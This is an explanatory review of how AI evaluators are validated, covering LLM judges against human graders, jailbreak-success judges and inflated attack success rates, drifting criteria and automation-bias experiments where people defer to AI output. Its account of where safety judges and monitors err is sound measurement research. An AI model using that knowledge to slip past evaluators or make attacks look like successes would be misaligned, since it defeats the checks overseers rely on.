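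The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns this comparison into a procedure for deciding whether a judge can stand in for a human grader:

1. Set one human grader aside and take the answers that this person graded.
2. For each answer, see whether the judge's score or the person's score is closer to the scores of the remaining graders.
3. Work out the person's lead, which is the share of answers on which the person is at least as close, minus the same share for the judge. The judge beats the person if a statistical test shows that this lead is smaller than a set allowance, often 15 percentage points.
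4. Repeat this for every grader. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 45 solutions to exam-style cases in German law. People wrote 15 alone and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Five human graders shared the work, giving each solution three blind reviews. On the 30 solutions people wrote alone or with AI help, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, beat three of the five graders and passed. On the 15 machine-written solutions, it beat none. Five other judges also failed on the machine-written solutions, and the best of them beat one grader.

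Generosity toward AI writing may explain why two of the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, scored the machine-written solutions about 17 or 18 points out of 100 above the human average. It does not explain the errors of GPT-5.4-mini, whose average score was within half a point of the human average for both groups but which misjudged particular solutions. Its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and it agreed less with people about whether the legal result was correct. Nagl and colleagues note that fluent writing can hide a missing step in this kind of legal argument, which is a plausible cause, but they did not test it.

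Small samples also contributed to the failure. Each human grader had scored only 7 to 11 of the machine-written solutions, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. The judge matched or beat one grader on six of nine solutions, which was too few to count as a win, but it matched or beat another on only one of 11. Averaged over the five graders, it matched or beat the person on 62% of the human-written or co-written solutions and 41% of the machine-written ones. The drop looks real, but both the pass and the failure are uncertain because there were so few solutions.

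If the drop holds up, it matters a great deal, because most AI evaluators grade AI output. Yeadon and colleagues also found larger errors on AI-written essays than on student essays when the models were given no sample essays, although in that case the models marked the AI-written essays too harshly.

Comparing AI graders with people can also mislead when the two grade different material. Sunkavalli measured the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences the separate marks for qualities such as grammar and argument. In the planned analysis, which compared AI graders on the Brazilian essays with human graders on some of the English ones, the AI graders appeared more prone to the effect. When both graded the same English essays, no AI grader showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two humans. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Asking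 for each mark separately roughly halved the effect.

### Counting successful attacks

Automated red-teamers need a judge to decide which of their attempts are jailbreaks, meaning attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or individual attempts that the judge counts as successful.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges that researchers often use to identify successful jailbreaks. One of the two test sets had 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, and people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had an accuracy of 85.5%, but a judge that never counted a success would have scored 78%. The JailbreakBench judge's precision was only 64.7%. Mu's percentages imply that it counted about 85 successes,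 of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. It would therefore report a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because the missed successes offset most of the false ones. Anyone who studied the replies it counted as successes to learn what had gone wrong would waste more than a third of their effort on false ones.

The best of the six, JADES, divides each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was 95.2% accurate and counted 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes. The team that built JADES also built one of the two test sets, which might have favored it, but JADES also came first on the 330 replies, which another team had assembled.

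False successes add up when a red-teamer makes many attempts per request and needs only one success. If the judge wrongly counts a share f of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a judge that is wrong on 1% of failed attempts. With 50 attempts per request, it would report a success rate of 39.5% against a system that never misbehaved. At JADES's 3.9%, the figure would be about 86%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since outright refusals are easy to recognize and a judge tends to make the same call on similar replies. But an error rate measured on single replies doesn't establish how accurate a success rate based on many attempts is, so the judge needs a separate check for that use.

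*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five methods of attack, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The study labeled only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. The result therefore shows how judges handle doubtful replies but is little guide to their overall accuracy. Doubtful replies still matter because they decide an attack's measured success rate. One popular method, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, owed a disproportionate share of its apparent success to the judge's mistakes.

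Scoring two attack methods with the same judge does not make them comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some methods may lead a model to produce confused replies that judges tend to count as successes, which makes those methods look stronger than they are. It also notes that studies seldom state what counts as a success. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT, one of the judges in Mu's comparison, rates how specific and convincing a reply is, so it can disagree with those labelers and still be right by its own definition.

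### When the reference label is wrong

Some apparent errors of an evaluator are errors in the labels used to check it. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took questions with source passages and changed one fact in each passage, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games into 35%. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged the answers against the original passages. Separately, Selvam and Ghosh gave one of the three, GPT-5.4, the changed fact and had it label each answer by whether it repeated the planted error. If a judge flagged an answer that did not repeat the error, they counted a false alarm.

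Human reviewers checked 25 of these false alarms. In 22, the judge was right to flag the answer, which had avoided the planted error but contained another one, such as crediting an accounting rule to the wrong body. In two more the label was mistaken, and one was unclear. The judges had to find any factual error, but the labels recorded only the planted one. Precision against these labels ranged from 78% to 94%, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answers, and probably understates how often the judges were right.

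Rechecking only the disagreements would be unfair, because it can only improve a judge's record. Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed 54 cases in which the judge and the label agreed, and confirmed 52. Six of the nine apparent misses were genuine. Only one person reviewed the cases, and the sample was chosen to explain the disagreements, so we can't use it to estimate how common real false alarms are. Still, the review shows that a team should read some disagreements before rejecting an evaluator for poor precision.

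### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want an evaluator to detect only while grading. A rule that evaluators must be validated before use assumes that people know this beforehand.

The researchers watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. Most worked on a task in which a model picks out the names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria for a good output and to write several possible checks for each criterion. Participants edited the criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their grades. They thought aloud during sessions of 45 to 75 minutes.

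Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Another, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before people have judged some outputs.

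The finding is slim evidence for a general claim, because it comes from nine people who worked for about an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. An exam board that has marked the same subject for decades presumably has steadier criteria. But the finding fits later work by Szymanski and colleagues, who found that different groups of people draw on both their expertise and the outputs they have seen when they define and revise criteria. The team at Honeycomb also refined its query grader in rounds.

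Criteria drift makes it harder, but not impossible, to validate an evaluator before using it. A team can have people grade real outputs until the criteria settle, write the criteria down, and then label a fresh sample blind. The team should not measure the evaluator's errors against the earlier labels, because some of those labels follow criteria it has since dropped. This process requires outputs from the system under test, but nobody has to see the evaluator's scores. Criteria drift is therefore a good reason to start human grading early, but a much weaker reason to release provisional scores.

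### New versions, new tasks and new systems

A validation study measures a particular version of an evaluator, with a particular prompt, on answers from particular sources. Providers often replace the models behind evaluators. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score shifted in every case:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
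|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. Agreement with the human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, so that teams tracking only agreement would miss the shifts. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, and the smallest would need about 100. During the study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4, so the English essays have no scores from it. A team that loses its grader this way has to switch whether or not it has validated a replacement.

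Results also transfer poorly between tasks that look alike. Habibullah and colleagues found that the 17 open-weight models' errors on the vision exam were unrelated to their errors on the machine learning exam (correlation −0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did worst on the first and tied for best on the second. Sunkavalli found that five of 11 graders changed noticeably in strictness between the Brazilian and the English essays. Several graders changed just as much when asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, even on the same essays.

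Labeled data are also far out of date compared with the systems being tested. The replies in Mu's comparison came from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all much weaker than the models now being released. Those replies can't show how often the same judges would be wrong about a current model.

How much work rechecking takes depends on what has changed. A new version of a grader can score the same essays, and the existing human scores still apply. Sunkavalli's whole audit, with more than 110,000 calls to the models, cost about $460. A new task or a new system under test produces different answers, and people have to label a sample of them before anyone knows the evaluator's error rates.

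## Experiments on people who see an AI judgment before making their own

An evaluator's mistakes do less damage if the people who read its output catch them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, at first mostly with automated aids in aircraft cockpits. They distinguish omission errors, in which someone misses a problem that the aid failed to report, from commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other available information contradicts it.

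### The cockpit experiments and the medical reviews

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

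Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one. Even so, they handled more of the 100 events correctly, 89 compared with 84 for students without the aid.

Medical studies show similarly mixed results. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who saw wrong computer output with clinicians who judged the same cases without it. The clinicians read heart traces in three of the experiments and checked drug orders in the fourth. Seeing the wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

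Goddard also describes four studies that recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a decision aid or reference source. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, answers changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers changed from right to wrong. These percentages look small partly because they cover all cases, including those where the advice was good, while the 26% figure covers only cases where the computer was wrong.

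*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically in diagnosis and where people had difficulty checking the output. Researchers had long assumed that the bias arises only when people have several things to do at once. Few of the 40 studies tested statistically whether people made more errors than a comparison group without automation. If the pattern is right, it is a concern for AI evaluation, because checking a score may mean reading a long transcript.

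Goddard cites a study of computer-aided detection in which readers easily dismissed the computer's false alarms because they differed from those people raise. An AI evaluator may therefore mislead people less if its mistakes are strange than if they are plausible.

### The pathology experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated by eye what percentage of the cells in each were tumor cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with a prediction from an image-recognition model. The predictions were the model's actual output, which was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

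The AI's help reduced the average error in the estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert had moved across that threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected an error and 38 overturned a correct first answer, even though the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The 38 make up about 7% of all assisted estimates, in line with the earlier medical studies.

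The 7% understates how persuasive the AI's wrong predictions were, because the AI was often right. If, for example, it was on the wrong side of the line for a fifth of the estimates, or 112, the experts would have abandoned a correct answer in about a third of those cases.

Part of the improvement could come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group did the second round without it. People who estimate by eye also give somewhat different answers when they repeat the task two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals probably happened by chance.

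### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumor cells, the AI predicts 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, so the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's prediction, which is enough to cross the 25% line. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.

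Rosbach and colleagues report an average weight of 0.51, but they used a variant that ignores direction. If the pathologist in the example had moved down to 10%, away from the AI, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, but the variant would be 0.25, which counts the change as reliance. A regression that keeps the direction is easier to interpret. It gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI averaged 0.54.

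Experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.48 with the countdown, up from 0.41 without it. They did not reverse correct answers more often under the countdown, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth, by an average of 28 points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Experts also gave the AI's prediction less weight when it was worse than their own first estimate, but it still influenced them.

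### Newer AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment that found the largest effects. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
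|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product's errors might be easier or harder to notice. Still, when the supposed AI was wrong, experts with long experience gave a wrong rating more than half the time.

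*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which physicians who made diagnoses with a leading language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose misleads people more than a bare number does, but found no study that tested this directly.

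In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to evaluation work. They had 2,784 people online check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task. Each person checked ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which had a wrong value.

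People caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. These results show that human review removes an AI's mistakes unevenly and leaves many of the conceptual ones in place. Everyone saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

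### Telling people that the tool may be wrong

Anyone who releases a provisional score will probably attach a warning to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) came close to testing the effect of such a warning. In the experiment, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for them. The software gave a correct alert for three patients, missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one for another three, and gave no alerts for the remaining three.

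The students knew that the system was still in development. Their instructions said that its alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong. The students were to check every alert against a drug reference built into the software, and to trust the reference if the two differed.

| Alerts | Cases with the dangerous drug prescribed | Cases with a safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
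| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

When the software was wrong, most students made the error it suggested, even though they had been warned and could open a reliable reference with one click. Lyell and colleagues did not include a group without the warning, so the warning may have prevented some errors.

The students in Skitka's experiment had a similar warning, but those with the aid still followed most of its wrong instructions. At the end, 37 of these 40 students correctly recalled that the aid was imperfect. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

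In a second experiment, Skitka compared warnings. The 144 students worked in crews of one or two, and the aid again made six omissions and gave six wrong instructions. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which resembles a "provisional" label on every score. The word made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, rather than that they could, made no clear difference either. With 48 crews in each group, however, a reduction smaller than about three quarters of an error out of six would probably have gone undetected.

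Working in pairs did not reduce errors either, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

Warning people that the tool may be wrong takes almost no time, but a warning strong enough to make them ignore the tool would also remove its benefits. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut dangerous prescriptions from 49% of cases to 8%, and a student who ignored every alert would have lost that benefit. A useful warning has to make people doubt the wrong outputs more than the right ones, and a general warning cannot do that.

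### Showing confidence and changing the display

Unlike a general warning, a confidence figure for each output could show people which outputs to doubt. Goddard cites a study in which people relied on a decision aid more appropriately when it showed updated confidence with each piece of advice than when it showed one fixed figure. This works only if the confidence is lower when the advice is wrong. Nobody has checked that for an unvalidated evaluator, and a wrong score with high confidence could be worse than a wrong score alone. Checking requires trusted labels, so people who lack the labels to validate an evaluator can't check its confidence figures either.

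Changing the display requires fewer labels. Goddard reports that clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. In another study, displays that described a problem led to fewer errors than displays that told people what to do about it. For a model grader, this suggests showing the passage that triggered a flag instead of the verdict "unsafe". People then have to reach a verdict themselves, which takes longer, and they may overlook good advice when it is less prominent.

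### Answering before seeing the output

People who answer first can compare the AI's answer with their own, but some still abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. The studies that found such changes in 6% to 11% of cases all had people answer first, as did Rosbach and colleagues. In a later experiment by Goddard, clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients and could revise them after seeing advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) reports that the advice improved 13.1% of the decisions. According to Lyell and colleagues, wrong advice also led some of these clinicians to replace a correct prescription.

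None of these studies randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice immediately, so they cannot show how much, if at all, answering first reduces the harm from bad advice. They do show that bad advice still causes some harm when people answer first.

The main drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's judgment is the time it takes, because someone has to judge every case without help. A team that uses a grader to avoid reading 10,000 transcripts loses that benefit if its members must read each transcript before they see the score. Answering first is practical for a small sample or for the few cases that decide a release. It also records what people thought before the AI influenced them, which is necessary for counting how often they reversed their answers.

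### Training people about the errors

In Skitka's second experiment, a third of the crews learned that people tend to rely too heavily on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. These crews followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other crews.

The difference makes sense because an instruction on the screen prompts people to check something. When the aid is silent, they can notice a problem only if they keep watching everything as if they had no aid. Training might therefore make engineers examine an AI evaluator's flags more critically without making them look for faults in the outputs it passed.

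This training was easy to provide because it was part of the briefing before the flights and did not require knowledge of the particular aid's weaknesses. It is less clear whether the effect lasts, since the students used their training immediately. Goddard also cites another study in which training appeared to make no difference.

### Accountability, pay and effort

Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Goddard lists two studies in which accountability made people more vigilant and reduced automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in hiring, notes that people in flight simulations showed less of this bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

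However, *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. It is also much harder for an organization to make reviewers feel responsible for their decisions than to announce that they are.

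In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but they were about as accurate as the other half. The bonus was small, and most people could not expect to win it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been trying their best on a difficult task.

Requiring extra work had a clearer effect. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected the AI's value rejected fewer values, so they let more of the AI's errors through but also changed fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for who the participants were and how long they spent. If people in an organization have to fill in a form to dispute a grader's score, a low number of disputes may therefore be weak evidence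 that the grader is accurate.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people become more careful after seeing the AI fail. The AI's first three values were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the rest. This made no difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. But nobody told them which of the first three were wrong, so some may not have noticed the errors.

General attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any of these measures. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues did not change anyone's attitude, so something else about the skeptics may explain why they did better. An organization could still avoid leaving all the checking to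 the people most enthusiastic about the evaluator.

### Whether people remember the caveat

People may use a score for months, and a label marking it as provisional has to work for that long. All of the experiments with warnings measured behavior in the same session as the warning, so they give no direct evidence on whether people forget a caveat sooner than the claim it qualified.

Social psychologists call this pattern the "sleeper effect". A message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember its content but stop connecting it with their reason for doubting it. A number like "3% unsafe" is easier to remember and repeat than the caveat that nobody has checked the grader on this kind of conversation. It is reasonable to expect the same effect with evaluation results, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

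Skitka's students remembered the caveat but still followed the aid, so a reminder beside every later use of a score might keep the caveat in people's minds without changing what they do.

### When following the advice is reasonable

Someone who follows a wrong AI judgment has not necessarily reasoned badly. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that people's errors with computer aids may often result from complex decision-making under uncertainty rather than from complacency, which seems the natural explanation. A person who cannot check everything does well to rely on a tool that is usually right, even though it will sometimes lead them to a wrong answer.

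Suppose that a person's estimate and the AI's are each right on average and have independent errors. Let v be the variance (average squared size) of the person's errors and u the variance of the AI's. The most accurate weighted average gives the AI's estimate a weight of v / (v + u), so a weight of one half is too much when u is greater than v.

- If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. The experts in the pathology study were close to that.
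- If the AI's errors are typically twice as large as the person's, u is 4v and the best weight is 0.2. Someone who still gives the AI a weight of 0.5 ends up with a variance of 0.25v + 0.25 × 4v = 1.25v, which is a quarter worse than ignoring the AI.
- In general, a weight of 0.5 beats ignoring the AI as long as u is less than 3v.

So even a fairly poor adviser improves the average estimate of people who move halfway toward its answer, which supports the objection. But a worse adviser makes their estimates less accurate, and someone with an immature evaluator does not know which kind they have. The benefit is also smaller if the AI and the person tend to make the same mistakes.

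Whether an aid improves results overall depends on how often it is right. In Skitka's experiment, the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students did better with it than without it. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. If prescribing a dangerous drug and withholding a safe one count as equal errors, the students made 0.57 errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. At those rates, the software would have to be right for about two thirds of patients to do more good than harm. The threshold could be higher, since people may check a more accurate tool less. Goddard notes that overtrust grows when an aid is highly but not perfectly reliable, and that people sometimes monitor a less reliable aid more carefully.

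Good average results can also depend on how often the cases that matter come up. The earlier worked example, in which the evaluator flagged 90 bad transcripts and 495 harmless ones, assumed that readers could tell them apart. If readers were instead as easily swayed as the medical students, they would confirm about 83 of the bad transcripts but also about 318 of the harmless ones. Only 21% of the transcripts they confirmed would be bad, barely above the 15% among all flagged transcripts. If they didn't know that the evaluator had flagged the transcripts, and made errors at the same rate as the students without alerts, they would confirm about 46 bad transcripts and 37 harmless ones, so 55% of those they confirmed would be bad.

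The students' error rates will not carry over exactly to people who read transcripts. But the example shows that readers who can see the AI's flag find more of the bad transcripts and also make many more false confirmations. That may be acceptable for a developer looking for bugs, but it is a problem for someone about to publish a rate of misbehavior or accuse someone of misconduct.

### From clinicians to engineers

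Most of these experiments tested clinicians or students, some tested pilots, and the largest tested online workers. None tested engineers reading an evaluation dashboard, who could plausibly be more or less careful than these participants.

Engineers may have written the grader's prompt and seen it fail, and they usually have more than ten seconds to decide. Experience in their field made the pathologists and radiologists rely less on the AI, but experience with a tool can have a different effect. In a study Goddard cites, people who had grown familiar with a particular aid monitored it less well.

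People reading a dashboard also have less to check it against. The pathologists had the tissue in front of them, and Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. An engineer who reads that 3% of 10,000 conversations were unsafe has to open individual transcripts to check that figure. Most engineers will not have estimated the rate beforehand, so their weight of advice cannot be calculated, and an observer could not tell how far the score moved them. A team that wants to release its model also has a motive to accept a good score, which the people in these experiments mostly lacked.

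An AI developer could fairly easily measure how seeing an evaluator's scores affects its own staff's judgments. It would need some transcripts with trusted labels, including several that the evaluator had scored wrongly. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the evaluator's scores and the other half would not. The difference between the two groups' error rates on the wrongly scored transcripts would show how much the scores mislead reviewers, and the difference on the rest would show how much the scores help.

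## How provisional results spoil the labels needed to check them

People validate an evaluator by comparing its output with human labels. If the labelers have already seen the output, some of their agreement comes from deferring to it, and the evaluator looks more accurate than it is.

Suppose a grader judges 70 of 100 replies correctly. Its reviewers would have judged all 100 correctly on their own, but they see the grader's verdicts first. They accept the 70 correct verdicts and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and correct the other 15. The grader's measured agreement with their labels is therefore 85%, because half of its errors are counted as correct.

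Measured agreement is a + d(1 − a), where a is the grader's accuracy and d is the share of its errors that reviewers accept. A result of 85% could come from a grader that is right 85% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from a grader that is right half the time and reviewers who accept 70% of its errors. The labels alone are not enough to tell which, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate of agreement more precise, not the estimate of accuracy.

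Statistical corrections that rely on the labels fail too. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the evaluator flagged 7.8% of transcripts, and blind labels brought the estimate down to the true rate of 1%. If reviewers accepted half of the evaluator's errors, the corrected estimate would be about 4.4%.

Labels from reviewers who have seen a grader's results also favor graders whose mistakes are hard to notice. Two graders might each be right 70% of the time, with one making only slips such as misspelled numbers and the other making only errors about definitions. If reviewers caught 82% of the slips and 31% of the errors about definitions, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, they would agree with the first grader about 75% of the time and with the second about 91% of the time.

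### The experiment on community conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the coronavirus pandemic. Community workers had created 20 labels for the quotes, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker who said relatives influenced a health decision. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

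One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the quote, each in a different form:

- a line of text below the quote that began "Suggested tags"
- the same line, beginning "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested labels in the answer form.

Schroeder and colleagues measured what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave.

| Annotators who had to choose a label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
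|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three forms, so telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. Highlighting produced the most unanimous labels.

They then scored GPT-4 as someone validating it would, using F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS / (P + S) and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Repeating the test with Llama 3.1 70B gave almost the same result, with F1 rising from 0.44 to 0.79.

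The suggestions also changed what the quotes appeared to show about the speakers. Without suggestions, annotators found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data. With GPT-4's plain suggestions, they found 19, so relying on data went from the rarest personal motive to one of the more common ones.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They took 66 to 79 seconds per quote on average, compared with 54 seconds for annotators without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Both groups failed built-in comprehension questions about equally often, so the annotators with suggestions were apparently still paying attention. If a manager had asked them whether they had checked the labels carefully, they would probably have said yes and believed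 it.

The size of the effect may differ in other work. The labels were subjective, and crowdworkers agreed only moderately about them even without suggestions. Experts, or people with a clearer definition of each label, might defer less. GPT-4 may also have reminded annotators of suitable labels they had overlooked among the 20, in which case 0.47 is too low a score for it. But 0.79 would still be unusable as a measure of GPT-4, because nobody can tell how much of the rise came from reminders and how much from deference.

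Comparing one AI model with another does not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the truth, Llama's F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against annotators who had worked alone. Such a comparison could easily count mistakes the models share as correct answers.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz et al., 2025) reports a milder effect. Two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. They could see the labels for the first 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then hid the labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed the labels again for another 160 texts. With two annotators and so few texts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

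### Pre-filled labels in linguistics

Linguists had this problem long before chatbots existed. They build treebanks, collections of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, to test parsers, the programs that work out that structure automatically. To save time, many projects have people correct a program's output instead of starting from scratch. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to a 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, which found that correcting was faster and gave better labels. Annotators also agreed on 96.5% of word classes when correcting, compared with 92.8% when starting from scratch. The higher agreement is ambiguous, because two people who correct the same output can agree by leaving in the same error.

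Berzak and colleagues tested the practice on 360 sentences written by learners of English, with five students who had months of experience. For each sentence, one student marked the structure from scratch and another reviewed the result. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting. This gave three answer keys for the same sentences:

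| Answer key | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82% | 82% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89% | 85% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84% | 88% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the key made from scratch, but each beat the other on the key made by correcting its own output, so at least one of the corrected keys ranked them wrongly. Each parser also scored higher on the key made from the other parser's output than on the one made from scratch, probably because the two shared some mistakes that reviewers had left uncorrected.

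The fifth student compared the keys without knowing where they came from, and preferred the one made from scratch in 58% to 64% of disagreements about sentence structure. That preference may be partly due to two people having gone over each sentence in that key instead of one, but the extra work cannot explain why the parsers changed places in the ranking.

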